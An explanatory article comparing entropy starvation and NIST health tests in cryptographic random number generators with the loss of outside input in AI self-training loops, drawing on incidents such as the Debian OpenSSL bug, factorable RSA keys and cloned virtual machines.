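# Entropy starvation and health tests: what AI training loops could borrow from cryptographic random number generators

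## How random number generators and self-training loops depend on outside input

A cryptographic random number generator is a device or program that produces bits (zeros and ones) that an outsider cannot predict. Encryption software turns those bits into keys, which protect data only if nobody can guess them. In most generators, a physical process, such as electrical noise in a circuit, supplies a modest amount of real unpredictability, and an algorithm stretches it into as much output as the computer asks for. If the physical process fails, the algorithm keeps running, and its output looks the same as before. In this condition, called entropy starvation, the generator has to produce output without enough fresh unpredictability.

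Some methods of training AI systems have a similar structure. A developer takes a model that learned from human writing, has it produce text or attempt tasks, and trains it again on the results. Something outside the loop, such as human text or a program that checks answers, supplies what the loop cannot generate on its own. The loop can keep running after that outside input stops. Cryptographic engineers have detailed rules for detecting this loss and recovering from it, but how many of those rules would be useful in AI training is an open question.

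### From noise to output

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its design rules for random number generators in three documents. *Special Publication (SP) 800-90A* specifies the deterministic generator, the algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long output. The current version dates from 2015, and a further revision was under way in February 2026, according to McKay's *Getting Randomness Right* (2026). SP 800-90B, *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (January 2018), covers how to build an entropy source, test it and estimate how much unpredictability it supplies. SP 800-90C, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* by Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2025), covers how to combine the source and the algorithm into a complete generator.

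Suppose a web server needs a 256-bit key. Before the server requests it, the random number generator is already drawing unpredictability from a noise source, which is a physical or software process. Physical noise sources use purpose-built hardware, such as a circuit that samples thermal noise. Non-physical ones use what the computer already has, such as the system time or mouse movements. Barker and colleagues assume that physical sources are generally more reliable, because it is hard to measure how unpredictable human actions and network events are.

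The raw samples may be lopsided or correlated. Health tests check them for signs that the noise source has failed. An optional deterministic step called conditioning then evens out or compresses the samples, often with a hash function, which scrambles an input of any length into a fixed-length string. The noise source, its health tests and any conditioning together make up the entropy source.

Barker and colleagues require 3s/2 bits of entropy to seed most deterministic generators at a security strength of s bits. A strength of s bits means that an attacker needs roughly 2^s basic operations to break the generator. At the 256-bit level, the seed needs 384 bits of entropy. Their example entropy source delivers at least five bits of entropy in every eight-bit output, so it has to deliver 77 outputs, or 616 bits in all, before the generator may produce anything.

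The algorithm uses the seed to set up its internal state, a set of secret values in memory. When the server's request arrives, the generator computes 256 bits from the state, updates the state, and returns the bits with a code for success or failure. Many designs add no new noise at this point. The generator can answer many more requests from the same seed. Adding fresh entropy to a running generator is a separate operation called reseeding.

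SP 800-90C allows random number generators to differ widely in how often they take in outside input. An RBG1 generator receives one seed from another generator and can never reseed. An RBG2 generator contains its own entropy source and may reseed from it. An RBG3 generator uses fresh entropy for every output.

### Min-entropy and Shannon entropy

The word "entropy" covers several measures of uncertainty. NIST uses min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely value:

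min-entropy = −log₂(p_max)

Here p_max is the probability of the most likely value. The measure answers an attacker's question: if I get one guess, how good is it? A source with min-entropy H gives the best single guess a success rate of 2^−H. Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure, averages over all values instead:

Shannon entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A coin that lands heads three times in four has a min-entropy of −log₂(3/4), or 0.415 bits per toss. Its Shannon entropy is (3/4 × 0.415) + (1/4 × 2), or 0.811 bits. For a fair coin, both measures equal one bit.

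An engineer who wants 384 bits of entropy from this coin and counts by Shannon entropy will stop after 474 independent tosses. The most likely result, all heads, then has a probability of about 2^−197, far above the engineer's target of 2^−384. Counting by min-entropy requires 926 tosses, about twice as many.

Researchers also use both measures to describe how varied a language model's text is, and the two can move in opposite directions. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained a small language model, GPT-2, on its own output for nine generations. At four of the sampling settings, the model used fewer distinct words by the end, yet the min-entropy of its word frequencies had risen because the most common word made up a smaller share of the text. A report that entropy rose during training is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which entropy was measured, and of what.

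### What processing cannot supply

Conditioning cannot add entropy because a deterministic function always gives the same output for the same input. If the most likely input has probability p, its output has probability at least p, and more if other possible inputs map to the same output. The min-entropy of the output is therefore at most that of the input. NIST SP 800-90B applies this limit in its entropy estimates and adds that conditioning may also lose entropy.

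Suppose a coin lands on one side 3/4 of the time, and a hash function with a 256-bit output takes one toss as its input. The output is one of two long strings. Both look patternless, but an attacker who knows the function can still guess the output correctly three times in four.

Conditioning can concentrate entropy. It can turn the 926 tosses into a shorter string with more entropy per bit, but it cannot increase the total entropy. McKay makes the same distinction on an introductory slide.

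The deterministic generator is under the same limit, but its output looks random because it uses ciphers or hash functions whose results show no usable pattern to anyone who lacks the internal state. Barker and colleagues give the example of a generator that uses AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. An adversary who can run 2^96 encryptions has a chance of about 2^−32, or one in four billion, of defeating it. An adversary who has the internal state can compute every later output until someone reseeds the generator with enough entropy. Barker and colleagues contrast this with entropy sources, which they compare to dice because the faces now showing don't help predict the next roll.

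A working entropy source usually has small statistical flaws, such as a slight bias toward one value, while a well-designed deterministic generator has none that anyone can detect. On a test of finished output, the algorithm would therefore score better than the physical process it depends on. *Zirah* (2026) describes a hardware signing device that was assessed using raw samples for this reason. Conditioning makes even a weak noise source look uniform, so the conditioned bytes reveal very little about it.

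### Four ways for a model to learn from itself

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one according to those probabilities. In a self-training loop, developers repeatedly train a model on data or rewards that the model or an earlier version of it produced.

In the simplest self-training loop, a model trains on text that an earlier copy wrote. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) had a model continue 4,200 short openings from Wikipedia articles. They used a quality filter to select 2,100 of the continuations and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy wrote the next batch, and so on, so only text passed from one generation to the next.

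In theory, such a loop could leave the model unchanged. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) includes a calculation showing that, with unlimited samples, a successor does best by matching its predecessor exactly. Real samples are finite, so rare outputs can go missing. If a model writes a certain kind of sentence once in a thousand outputs, there is about a 12% chance that 2,100 independent samples will contain none, and the successor then has no examples of it to learn from in that batch. Over many generations, such gaps add up. Researchers call it model collapse when repeated training on model output makes a model lose rare cases, diversity or accuracy.

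Developers can also include some human data in the loop. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the training data in each round as a mixture of human data and the model's own output, where λ is the synthetic share. When λ = 1, the model trains only on its own output.

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, by contrast, the model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A verifier (a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model) checks whether each attempt is correct, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The verdicts can come from outside the model even though it writes all the text.

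In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself. This is safe for a chess program in one respect, because the rules of chess determine who won. Language models do not always have such rules. If one copy sets problems, another solves them, and a third grades the answers, the training may receive no outside input.

The last version is the agentic learning loop. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or browsing the web. In this loop, the agent writes memories, notes or skills that change its later behaviour, whether or not its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) also change. For example, an agent might fail to log in to a server and note that the password has expired. If the real cause was a typing error, later sessions start from a false record.

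### The proposed correspondence

The table pairs the parts of a generator with the parts of a learning loop. These pairings are a hypothesis inferred from the two fields, not an established result in either. The following sections test them against theory and experiment.

| Random number generator | Learning loop | What the pair would have in common | Where the pairing may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
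| Noise source | External signal: data or feedback that does not depend on the current model for its content or correctness | Supplies what the rest of the system cannot make | Noise only has to be unpredictable; a training signal has to be informative |
| Deterministic generator | Model | Turns a limited supply into output without limit | The generator's algorithm stays fixed; training changes the model |
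| Health test | Training monitor | Detects the loss of the supply | Engineers can list the ways a circuit fails; a training signal can go wrong in less familiar ways |
| Reseeding | Fresh data | Restores contact with the outside | Enough new entropy makes an attacker's knowledge of the old state useless; fresh data only mix with what the model has already learned |

The first row is the most important and has the most obvious weakness. A stream of fair coin tosses would be a perfect noise source but worthless as training data. Entropy in NIST's sense is therefore not what a loop needs from outside, and the coin tosses would pass a monitor that measured only unpredictability.

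A second difficulty is that computation can add skill even though it cannot add entropy. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, and a program that plays itself under those rules can become far stronger without any further outside information. So the counting argument that conditioning cannot add entropy does not show that a closed learning loop must stagnate. It supports only the narrower claim that a loop with no outside input cannot learn facts about the world that were absent from its starting model, rules and data.

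The table has some support from work on machine learning alone. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* models each round of self-training as a weighted average of external correction and self-retention. If external correction has a weight of 10%, each round removes a tenth of the remaining gap between the model and the outside reference, and if it has a weight of zero, the gap doesn't change. This comes close to the table's first and last rows, though in a far simpler setting than real training.

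The parts of this comparison come from separate literatures, and as of early December 2026 no known publication covers all of it. The nearest precedent is probably *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025), which addresses model collapse together with related failures in image generators and reinforcement learning. It also groups remedies that researchers had found separately, including mixing in real data and rewarding a model for keeping its choices varied. The "reservoir" in its title resembles the entropy that a noise source supplies.

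Self-training loops for language models depend directly on random number generators, because the models use random numbers to pick their tokens. Liu and Han found that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gave every request in a batch the same random draws when the requests shared a seed. They ran the same self-training loop with two seeding methods. When all requests in all generations used one seed, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When each generation used a new shared seed, the share ended at 0.95. With the fixed seed, training made the tokens picked in one generation more probable, and the identical draws in the next generation picked them again by a wider margin.

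The damage required random draws that were both shared across requests and repeated across generations, so it does not quite match entropy starvation. When each request had its own seed, the text stayed varied even though the same seeds were reused in every generation. Better random numbers also did not replace an external signal. With independent seeds throughout, three of the eight models still became incoherent within three generations, while their diversity scores stayed high.

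## What happens when a generator runs short of randomness

For about two years, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, shipped a faulty copy of the encryption library OpenSSL. It had so little entropy that it could produce only 294,912 different keys of any given size, few enough for an attacker to generate them all in advance. Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) recount in *Mining Your Ps and Qs* that Bello discovered the error in May 2008. When they scanned the internet almost four years later, 53,141 computers were still using one of these keys for remote login.

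Entropy starvation is dangerous in this case for three reasons. First, nothing stops working, because a guessable key encrypts data as well as any other. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, writes in *Health tests in 90B*, "Everything works fine, just insecure." Second, the output looks normal, because a single weak key resembles a strong one. Third, fixing the software does not replace the keys it has already made, and an attacker can exploit them years later without touching the machine that produced them.

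A generator can start before it has collected enough entropy, or lose its entropy source while running. Copying a virtual machine causes a separate problem, because two generators then hold the same secret state.

### Keys made just after first boot

Heninger and colleagues scanned the whole public IPv4 address space, the internet's original set of about four billion addresses. In October 2011 they collected 5.8 million distinct certificates from 12.8 million hosts using TLS, the protocol that secures websites. Between February and April 2012 they collected keys from 10.2 million hosts using SSH, a protocol for remote login.

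Many of the keys used RSA, in which the public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor N can compute the private key. Factoring N is impractical for a single well-made key, but two keys that share a prime are easy to break. For example, Euclid's algorithm quickly finds that the greatest common divisor of 77 and 91 is 7, and division then gives 77 = 7 × 11 and 91 = 7 × 13. For 1,024-bit numbers, finding the greatest common divisor takes about 15 microseconds.

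The survey had 11.2 million distinct values of N, and testing every pair would have taken 30 years. The researchers instead computed the greatest common divisor of each N and the product of all the others, which exceeds 1 only if N shares a prime with another key. Arranging the multiplications efficiently cut the work to 1.3 hours on a computer rented for about $5.

DSA, a signature algorithm, needs a fresh secret number for every signature. If a device uses the same number to sign two different messages, anyone who sees both signatures can compute the device's private key.

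| What Heninger and colleagues found | TLS hosts | SSH hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Same key as another host, for any reason | 60.50% | 65.00% |
| Same key because of a factory default or low entropy | 5.57% | 9.60% |
| RSA private key computed from a shared prime | 0.50% | 0.03% |
| DSA private key computed from a repeated secret number | not reported | 1.03% |

Most of the repetition in the first row is harmless, because hosting companies often put one key on many servers. Most of the TLS figure in the second row comes from factory defaults, and low entropy accounts for only 0.34% of TLS hosts. The third and fourth rows are more serious, because the researchers obtained working private keys from public data alone.

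Nearly all the weak keys came from routers, firewalls, server management cards and similar devices. These devices often make their keys automatically when first switched on, and they may have no keyboard, mouse or disk, which supply a desktop computer with irregular timings. To reproduce the problem, Heninger and colleagues disabled the entropy sources that a cheap device would lack and started a Linux machine 1,000 times. The system's random output was entirely predictable at the point where the SSH server normally starts. During a typical start, the kernel (the core of the operating system) took 66 seconds to mix any collected entropy into this output, and the SSH server had read from it well before then.

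Devices that start in the same state can generate keys that share only one prime, because OpenSSL mixes the current time, in whole seconds, into its generator while it searches for primes. The devices find the same first prime, but their results can differ if the clock moves to the next second during the search for the second. Heninger and colleagues saw this pattern when they generated 14 million keys under controlled conditions. This small, late variation makes the keys less secure, because an outsider can work out the private keys from two public keys that share one prime but not from two identical ones.

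A shortage of entropy at startup can also have lasting effects. Dropbear, a small SSH server, takes 32 bytes from the operating system when it launches and then, for practical purposes, adds no more randomness. Heninger and colleagues found two Dropbear hosts on the internet producing the same sequence of secret numbers, and the two still matched an hour later. Their operating systems may have gathered plenty of entropy by then, but the running servers never received it.

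Examining one device's key could not have revealed these faults. An earlier survey team noticed repeated keys in 2011 but dismissed them as "curious, but not very frequent". The comparison across millions of keys can also miss weak ones, because a starved device with an accurate clock could make a key that is unique but depends only on the moment the device started. An attacker who can estimate that moment has few keys to try.

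### Surveys since 2012

Developers patched the Linux kernel after the disclosure, but Hastings, Fried and Heninger still found weak keys in many network devices in their follow-up, *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*. In 2016, they factored 313,000 of 81 million distinct RSA keys, about 0.4%, according to *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*.

The share has since fallen sharply. Bitsight's *Flawed pseudorandom number generators* reports that 13,652 of about 86 million scanned keys shared a prime. Raw shares from different surveys are hard to compare because a weak key is more likely to have a match in a larger collection, so Bitsight also sampled 10 million keys from each year. The number sharing a prime fell from over 20,000 in the 2015 sample to just over 1,200 in the 2021 sample, and most of the affected devices still online were models that earlier studies had already reported.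 SandboxAQ's *Surveying public keys used on the Internet* found no keys with this flaw apart from leftovers of the Debian bug.

Two surveys also looked for other patterns. *DROIDCCT* (2026) tested 505 million RSA keys from Android devices and found 94 weak ones, about one in 5.4 million. Some came from devices with a Google Tensor chipset and outdated firmware. In June, Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) described many keys containing regularly spaced blocks of zeros, including some in expired certificates issued to Yahoo and Verizon. The regular spacing looks more like the result of a programming error than a shortage of entropy. These keys went unnoticed in public collections until someone searched for that pattern, so the falling count of shared primes does not show that weak keys in general have disappeared.

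### Waiting for entropy or answering at once

An operating system that is short of entropy can make programs wait, or it can give them output anyway. Linux long offered both options, through an interface called /dev/random that could make programs wait and another called /dev/urandom that always returned output immediately. Every open-source package that Heninger and colleagues examined used /dev/urandom to make keys, against the advice in the Linux documentation. One reason was that /dev/random often made programs wait even when the system had more than enough entropy.

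Heninger and colleagues recommended an interface that would wait until the system had collected enough entropy once, and then never wait again. Linux added one in 2014, called getrandom(), as Valsorda explains in *The Linux CSPRNG Is Now Good!*

In September 2019, Darwish (2019) told the kernel developers that a test version of Linux 5.3 always froze while starting on a ThinkPad laptop. A filesystem change had grouped small disk requests, apparently removing some of the irregular disk activity that supplied entropy. Darwish traced the freeze to the login manager, which was waiting for 16 random bytes from getrandom(). The laptop could not finish starting without those bytes, and while it waited, there was too little activity to generate them. Two weeks later, Bakke (2019), in *[core-updates] Entropy starvation during boot* reported occasional freezes on another Linux system, which ended when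 someone moved the mouse or pressed keys.

People noticed this shortage at once because getrandom() waited. With /dev/urandom, the laptop would have started normally and the login manager would have received bytes of unknown quality. But a computer that will not start is also a serious fault, and Valsorda writes that other developers had to talk Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, out of removing the wait.

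Torvalds (2019) instead merged a patch that produces entropy on demand. The kernel reads a counter of processor cycles, sets a timer and repeatedly runs its task scheduler. The exact moment the timer fires depends on caches and other fine details of the processor, and the kernel counts one bit of entropy each time it fires. Donenfeld (2022), in *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18*, calls the method "partially voodoo". The one-bit figure is an assumption about processors in general. On a processor whose timing varies less than expected, the kernel would stop waiting too early, with no visible symptom.

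Donenfeld, who helps maintain the kernel's generator, tried in March 2022 to make /dev/urandom wait as well. Simulated machines for several less common processor types then froze during start-up, and Torvalds reversed the change the next day, as Edge (2022) reports in *Problems emerge for a unified /dev/\*random*. After the reversal, getrandom() waits at start-up until the kernel has counted 256 bits, and the kernel uses timing variation to keep the wait short. The kernel also tries to collect timing variation when a program reads from /dev/urandom, but on a processor without a suitable cycle counter the read can still return predictable data.

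The frozen machines also led Donenfeld to an older fault. Their start-up scripts loaded a random seed saved from the previous session, then read a new seed from /dev/urandom to save for the next one. The kernel did not use the loaded seed until it had finished initialising, so the script could replace a good seed with a predictable one. Donenfeld's fix hashes the old seed with the new output and saves the result. This preserves the old seed's entropy even if the new output adds none. A model that trains only on its latest output, after its developers have discarded the human data, runs a comparable risk. This parallel is an inference, and training data do not combine as neatly as hashed seeds.

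### Leftovers from a self-test

A generator can output predictable values even when its noise source works. Yubico built the YubiKey FIPS Series, a line of small security devices, to meet US government standards. Each device tested itself at power-up, and on two firmware versions these tests left predictable data in the buffer that stored random values for later use. The first operations after power-up used this data, according to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019). Once the data was used up, the device worked correctly until the next power-up.

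The leftovers made as many as 80 bits predictable. Yubico judged that this posed no practical danger to RSA keys, which have at least 2,048 bits. ECDSA, a relative of DSA, uses a secret 256-bit number for each signature. With 80 of those bits fixed, an attacker who collected several signatures could reconstruct the private key.

Yubico's own staff found the fault in mid-March 2019. The company began supplying corrected firmware on 30 April and published its advisory on 13 June, saying it knew of no resulting breaches. NIST now lists the module's certificate as revoked. A test of the noise source would not have detected this fault, because it lay between the generator and the programs using its output.

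### Losing the source during operation

A generator seeded with enough entropy can run securely for a long time after losing its source, because its secret state remains unpredictable. This is why Valsorda writes that entropy "does not run out". But if an attacker learns the state, the generator cannot reseed to make its output unpredictable again. Any program that takes random numbers directly from the source has a problem as soon as the source fails.

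AMD's Zen 5 processors have an instruction called RDSEED that supplies random numbers. The processor sets a one-bit flag to show whether each request succeeded. In October 2025, Price (2025) reported to the Linux developers that Zen 5 chips could return zero while signalling success. Under a heavy load on the processor and memory, this happened in more than 10% of apparently successful requests. A random 32-bit value should be zero about once in four billion requests.

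A week after Price's report, AMD confirmed in a bulletin that the fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form. Until updates arrived, AMD advised programmers to use the 64-bit form or to treat every zero as a failure and try again. Kernel developers merged Price's fix on 28 October.

In reply to Price, Donenfeld calculated that the kernel collects enough extra bits to tolerate the fault. Even if RDSEED were its only source, the kernel would take 768 bits before its first output. A 10% failure rate would leave about 688 good bits, 2.69 times what it needs. Programs that used RDSEED directly might have no such margin. Donenfeld also pointed out that a companion instruction, RDRAND, passes its values through a deterministic generator in the chip, so probably nobody would notice if part of that generator's key were zeros.

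Müller (2021) proposed treating the loss of a source during operation like a new start. If a health test on the running source failed, the kernel would set its entropy count to zero and make programs wait until it had collected more entropy. This makes the failure visible but gives up the protection of a good earlier seed.

If the comparison holds, most self-training loops resemble a generator that starts with a good seed and then loses its entropy source, because they begin with a model that has already learned from human data. Using a generator does not degrade its seed, but training on poor data can damage what a model learned earlier, so there may be less time to notice that a loop has lost its source.

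### Cloned virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer whose complete state can be saved in a file called a snapshot. Donenfeld explains that if an operator starts two machines from the same snapshot, their generators hold the same data and internal key, so they produce the same random numbers. Even if the saved state contains enough entropy to make the output impossible for an outsider to guess, anyone who sees one machine's output also learns what the other will produce.

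The consequences can be as serious as those of a missing seed. Two cloned machines might encrypt different messages with the same key and the same number, which was supposed to be unique. Many ciphers no longer protect the messages when this happens. The shared seeds that Liu and Han found in vLLM caused the same kind of duplication.

More entropy at the original start-up would not help, since the snapshot would copy that too. The cloned machine needs a signal that it is a copy. Since version 5.18, Linux can receive this signal from the software that runs the virtual machine, along with a new identifier. The kernel hashes the identifier into its entropy pool so that the two machines diverge. WireGuard, a program for encrypted network connections, also discards its current keys when it receives the signal. The signal arrives slightly late, so a brief overlap remains, but Donenfeld estimates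 that the change cuts it from five minutes to some microseconds.

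## How health tests watch an entropy source

Health tests protect against only some of the failures described so far. They check samples from the noise source, so they can detect a circuit that has stopped producing noise, but not two cloned machines that share a secret state or a buffer that holds leftover data from a self-test. NIST requires health tests in every entropy source because a change in temperature, humidity or the surrounding electric field can disrupt a working noise source.

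Every device needs its own tests, even if a laboratory has already tested the product. Kelsey points out that the laboratory examines output from one device, or a handful at best, while a successful product may have millions of copies. Hill and Jackson (2019) write in *NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments* that almost all noise sources behave differently under different conditions, such as temperature, voltage or workload, and that most physical ones also vary from one part to the next.

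NIST's health tests check an entropy source against its assessed min-entropy per sample, H. They raise an alarm when the samples would be very unlikely if H were correct. Engineers cannot use the usual statistical tests for randomness because those look for unbiased, independent bits, and raw noise almost always fails them even when the source is healthy. If the comparison with AI training holds, a developer would also have to state how much external signal a training loop should receive before a monitor could detect a shortfall.

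### Start-up, continuous and on-demand tests

Start-up tests run after the device powers up or reboots, before anything uses the entropy source. NIST requires them to cover at least 1,024 consecutive samples. The source must hold these samples back until the tests finish and may then use or discard them.

Continuous tests check every sample for as long as the source operates. They must use little computation and almost never raise a false alarm, so they usually catch only gross failures. The source can release output without waiting for them, so some bad samples can get out before there is enough evidence for an alarm.

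On-demand tests run when a user or another part of the system requests them. The source must support them, but no one is required to request them. Restarting the device counts as an on-demand test if the start-up tests then run immediately.

A device checks its deterministic generator with a known-answer test, in which it runs the generator on a fixed input and compares the output with the correct one. This test doesn't work for a noise source because its output has no correct value.

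OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes an open-source security chip that tests its entropy source less thoroughly at startup so the rest of the system does not have to wait long. After a reset, the chip tests only 384 bits by default before it delivers its first seed. Once software switches it to its standards-compliant mode, the default test window grows to 2,048 bits, and two windows in a row must pass before the chip delivers another seed. A signal sent with each seed can indicate to the receiving hardware which level of testing the seed passed.

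### Failure, signal, detection and reaction

Kelsey divides the work of a health test into four steps. The first is a failure, which is anything that makes the entropy estimate wrong. The failure has to produce a signal, meaning an observable change in behaviour. A test then detects the signal, and the device reacts to prevent a loss of security.

Kelsey's examples involve oscillators, which many chips use as noise sources. Saarinen's *On Entropy and Bit Patterns of Ring Oscillator Jitter* (2021) describes the usual design. An odd number of inverters, circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, form a loop whose output keeps switching between the two values. Heat causes jitter, which is slight variation in the timing of the switches. The generator reads the output at regular intervals set by a separate clock. The more jitter builds up between readings, the harder the next bit is to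 predict.

| Step | The oscillator locks to the clock | Timing varies less than the designers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Jitter no longer affects the bits | The noise is weaker than the entropy estimate assumed |
| Signal | The output bit stays constant | The measured sampling interval repeats too often |
| Detection | The Repetition Count Test finds a long run | A test finds too many repeated intervals |
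| Reaction | The generator reports an error and shuts down | The generator reports an error and shuts down |

The second example depends on a measurement inside the circuit, because the output bits might not show the weakness soon enough. NIST normally requires tests on the raw samples, since later processing can hide a fault, but Kelsey writes that checking internal values is sometimes the only way to find a problem quickly.

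A health test can raise a false alarm when the source is working, or miss a real loss of entropy. A continuous test may process millions of bits, so even a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would repeatedly interrupt a healthy device. Designers therefore choose very low false alarm rates, which causes the tests to miss many real failures.

### The Repetition Count Test

The Repetition Count Test detects a source that has become stuck on one value. It needs to remember only the latest value and a counter:

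1. Store the first sample and set the counter to 1.
2. Compare the next sample with the stored value.
3. If they match, add 1 to the counter, and report a failure if it has reached the cutoff C.
4. If they differ, store the new sample and set the counter back to 1.
5. Return to step 2.

For the samples 7, 7, 7, 2, the counter goes 1, 2, 3, 1. The cutoff depends on the min-entropy per sample, H, and the acceptable false alarm rate, α:

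C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". NIST derives the formula from the probability that a healthy source produces C identical samples in a row. Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely value, p₂ that of the next, and so on. If the samples are independent, the probability that C samples all equal value i is pᵢ^C. Adding up over all the values gives

Σ pᵢ^C ≤ p₁^(C−1) × Σ pᵢ = p₁^(C−1)

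The inequality holds because no pᵢ is larger than p₁, and the last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. Since p₁ = 2^−H, the bound equals 2^(−H(C−1)). This is at most α exactly when H(C−1) is at least −log₂(α), and the formula gives the smallest whole number C that satisfies this condition.

With H = 2 and α = 2^−20, about one in a million, the cutoff is 1 + 20/2 = 11. The bound is exact for a source with four equally likely values, where the probability that 11 samples in a row are identical is 4 × (1/4)^11 = 2^−20.

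The test is good at detecting a source that is completely stuck but poor at detecting one that has only weakened. NIST gives the example of a source with eight bits of min-entropy per sample and a cutoff of six identical samples in a row, which allows about one false alarm in 10^12 samples. Suppose the source deteriorates until each sample has a 1/16 chance of matching the one before, so that it supplies only four bits. An alarm requires five matches in a row, and the chance of that is 1 in 16^5, or 1 in 1,048,576, so the source would typically produce about a million weak samples before the alarm.

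A lower cutoff would shorten the delay. With a cutoff of four, an alarm needs only three matches, which takes about 4,096 (16^3) samples. But a healthy source could then cause a false alarm as often as once in about 17 million (2^24) samples.

### The Adaptive Proportion Test

The Adaptive Proportion Test checks whether a value has become too common, even if its appearances are scattered. It takes one sample as a reference and counts how often the same value appears in a fixed window that includes the reference. If the count reaches the cutoff, the test reports a failure. Otherwise, it starts again with the first sample after the window as the new reference. The window is 1,024 samples for a binary source, which produces only two values, and 512 for any other source.

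For this test, the designer chooses the smallest cutoff that a healthy source would reach in at most a fraction α of windows. The calculation uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of heads in a series of coin tosses. NIST lists these example cutoffs for α = 2^−20:

| Type of source | Min-entropy per sample | Cutoff | Cutoff as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
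| Binary | 0.2 | 941 of 1,024 | 92% |
| Binary | 0.4 | 840 of 1,024 | 82% |
| Binary | 0.6 | 748 of 1,024 | 73% |
| Binary | 0.8 | 664 of 1,024 | 65% |
| Binary | 1 | 589 of 1,024 | 58% |
| Other | 0.5 | 410 of 512 | 80% |
| Other | 1 | 311 of 512 | 61% |
| Other | 2 | 177 of 512 | 35% |
| Other | 4 | 62 of 512 | 12% |
| Other | 8 | 13 of 512 | 3% |

A fair coin produces one bit of entropy per toss. In a window of 1,024 tosses, about 512 should match the first, with a standard deviation of 16. The cutoff of 589 is nearly five standard deviations above 512, so a fair coin will hardly ever reach it.

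If the coin begins to land heads three times in four, a window that starts with heads will contain about 768 heads, and the test will report a failure. But a window that starts with tails will contain only about 257 tails and will pass. NIST therefore lets designers of binary sources count both values, so that the test can detect the bias in the first window whichever value comes first.

Small biases take much longer to find. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time reaches the cutoff in about 3% of windows, so the test would need an average of about 30 windows, or about 31,000 tosses, to detect the bias.

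In NIST's example, how quickly the tests detect the loss of entropy depends on how the source fails. If it drops from eight bits to four because it produces only 16 of its 256 values, all equally often, the reference value will appear about 33 times in the first window. That is well above the cutoff of 13, so the Adaptive Proportion Test raises an alarm almost at once. If all 256 values remain equally common and only immediate repeats increase, the expected count stays at about three. The fault would then probably have to be detected by the Repetition Count Test, which takes about a million samples.

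### Patterns that pass both tests

A source can lose all its entropy without triggering either test. OpenTitan gives the example of the string 010101…, which has equal numbers of zeros and ones but almost no entropy, because anyone who has seen the pattern can predict the next bit.

The chip therefore adds a Markov test, which counts how often neighbouring bits differ. About half of neighbouring pairs should differ in a fair sequence. Too many changes suggest that the source is oscillating regularly, and too few suggest that the clock is reading the same state several times. The chip also runs a bucket test, which counts how often each of the 16 possible four-bit samples appears and checks whether any are too common.

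The table below applies the definitions of these tests to four outputs from a one-bit source. The cutoffs assume one bit of min-entropy and a false alarm rate of 2^−20.

| Output | Actual min-entropy per bit | Repetition Count Test, cutoff 21 | Adaptive Proportion Test, cutoff 589 | Neighbouring bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000000… | 0 | Alarm after 21 samples | Alarm after 589 samples | 0% |
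| Independent bits, three-quarters ones | 0.415 | Alarm after about 1,700 samples on average | Alarm in the first window that starts with a one | 37.5% |
| 010101… | 0 | No alarm | No alarm | 100% |
| 00110011… | 0 | No alarm | No alarm | 50% |

The last pattern would also pass a Markov test on a single stream of bits. A test that compared each bit with the one two places earlier would catch it, since the two always differ, but it would miss other patterns. No fixed set of simple counts can cover all of them, so designers have to know which patterns their source is likely to produce when it breaks.

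### Why a cautious entropy claim weakens the tests

*The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs* (Hill, 2024) concludes that the standard cutoffs give both tests low power for most noise source designs. Power is the probability that a test detects a given failure. A test has one false alarm rate for a given source, but its power depends on how the source fails. The Repetition Count Test is unlikely to detect a failure that does not cause long runs, and the Adaptive Proportion Test is unlikely to detect one that does not make a single value much more common.

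Hill traces the low power to the entropy figure that designers put into the formulas. The apparent entropy of a source depends only on how often its most common value appears. The assessed entropy is usually lower because it also accounts for dependence between samples, and designers may reduce it further as a precaution. NIST mentions claiming less entropy as a way to reduce false alarms. A lower figure raises the cutoff, which lets a source deteriorate further before the test raises an alarm.

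Hill (2024), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the APT*, compared cutoffs based on claimed and apparent entropy for Jitter Entropy, a software library that collects unpredictability from small variations in processor timing. In a billion raw samples from an Intel machine, the most common value appeared about once in 206 samples, an apparent entropy of 7.69 bits per sample. The library's claimed entropy was only a third of a bit per sample. For a false alarm rate of 2^−30 and a window of 512 samples, the cutoff was 459 using the claimed entropy and 18 using the apparent entropy.

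If a fault cuts the apparent entropy in half, the most common value appears about once in 14 samples, and a window that starts with it contains about 37 copies. A cutoff of 18 would catch the change within a few dozen windows, but a cutoff of 459 almost certainly never would, because one value would have to fill nine-tenths of the window.

A high cutoff can still be reasonable. Kelsey advises designers to build a source that delivers more entropy than they claim, and to set the tests to detect a fall below the claim. On this view, Jitter Entropy can safely lose half its apparent entropy, as long as each sample still supplies a third of a bit. This works if the claim is low only to leave a safety margin. If the claim is low because samples depend on one another, a fault could strengthen that dependence and push the true entropy below the claim without making any value common enough to trigger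 the test.

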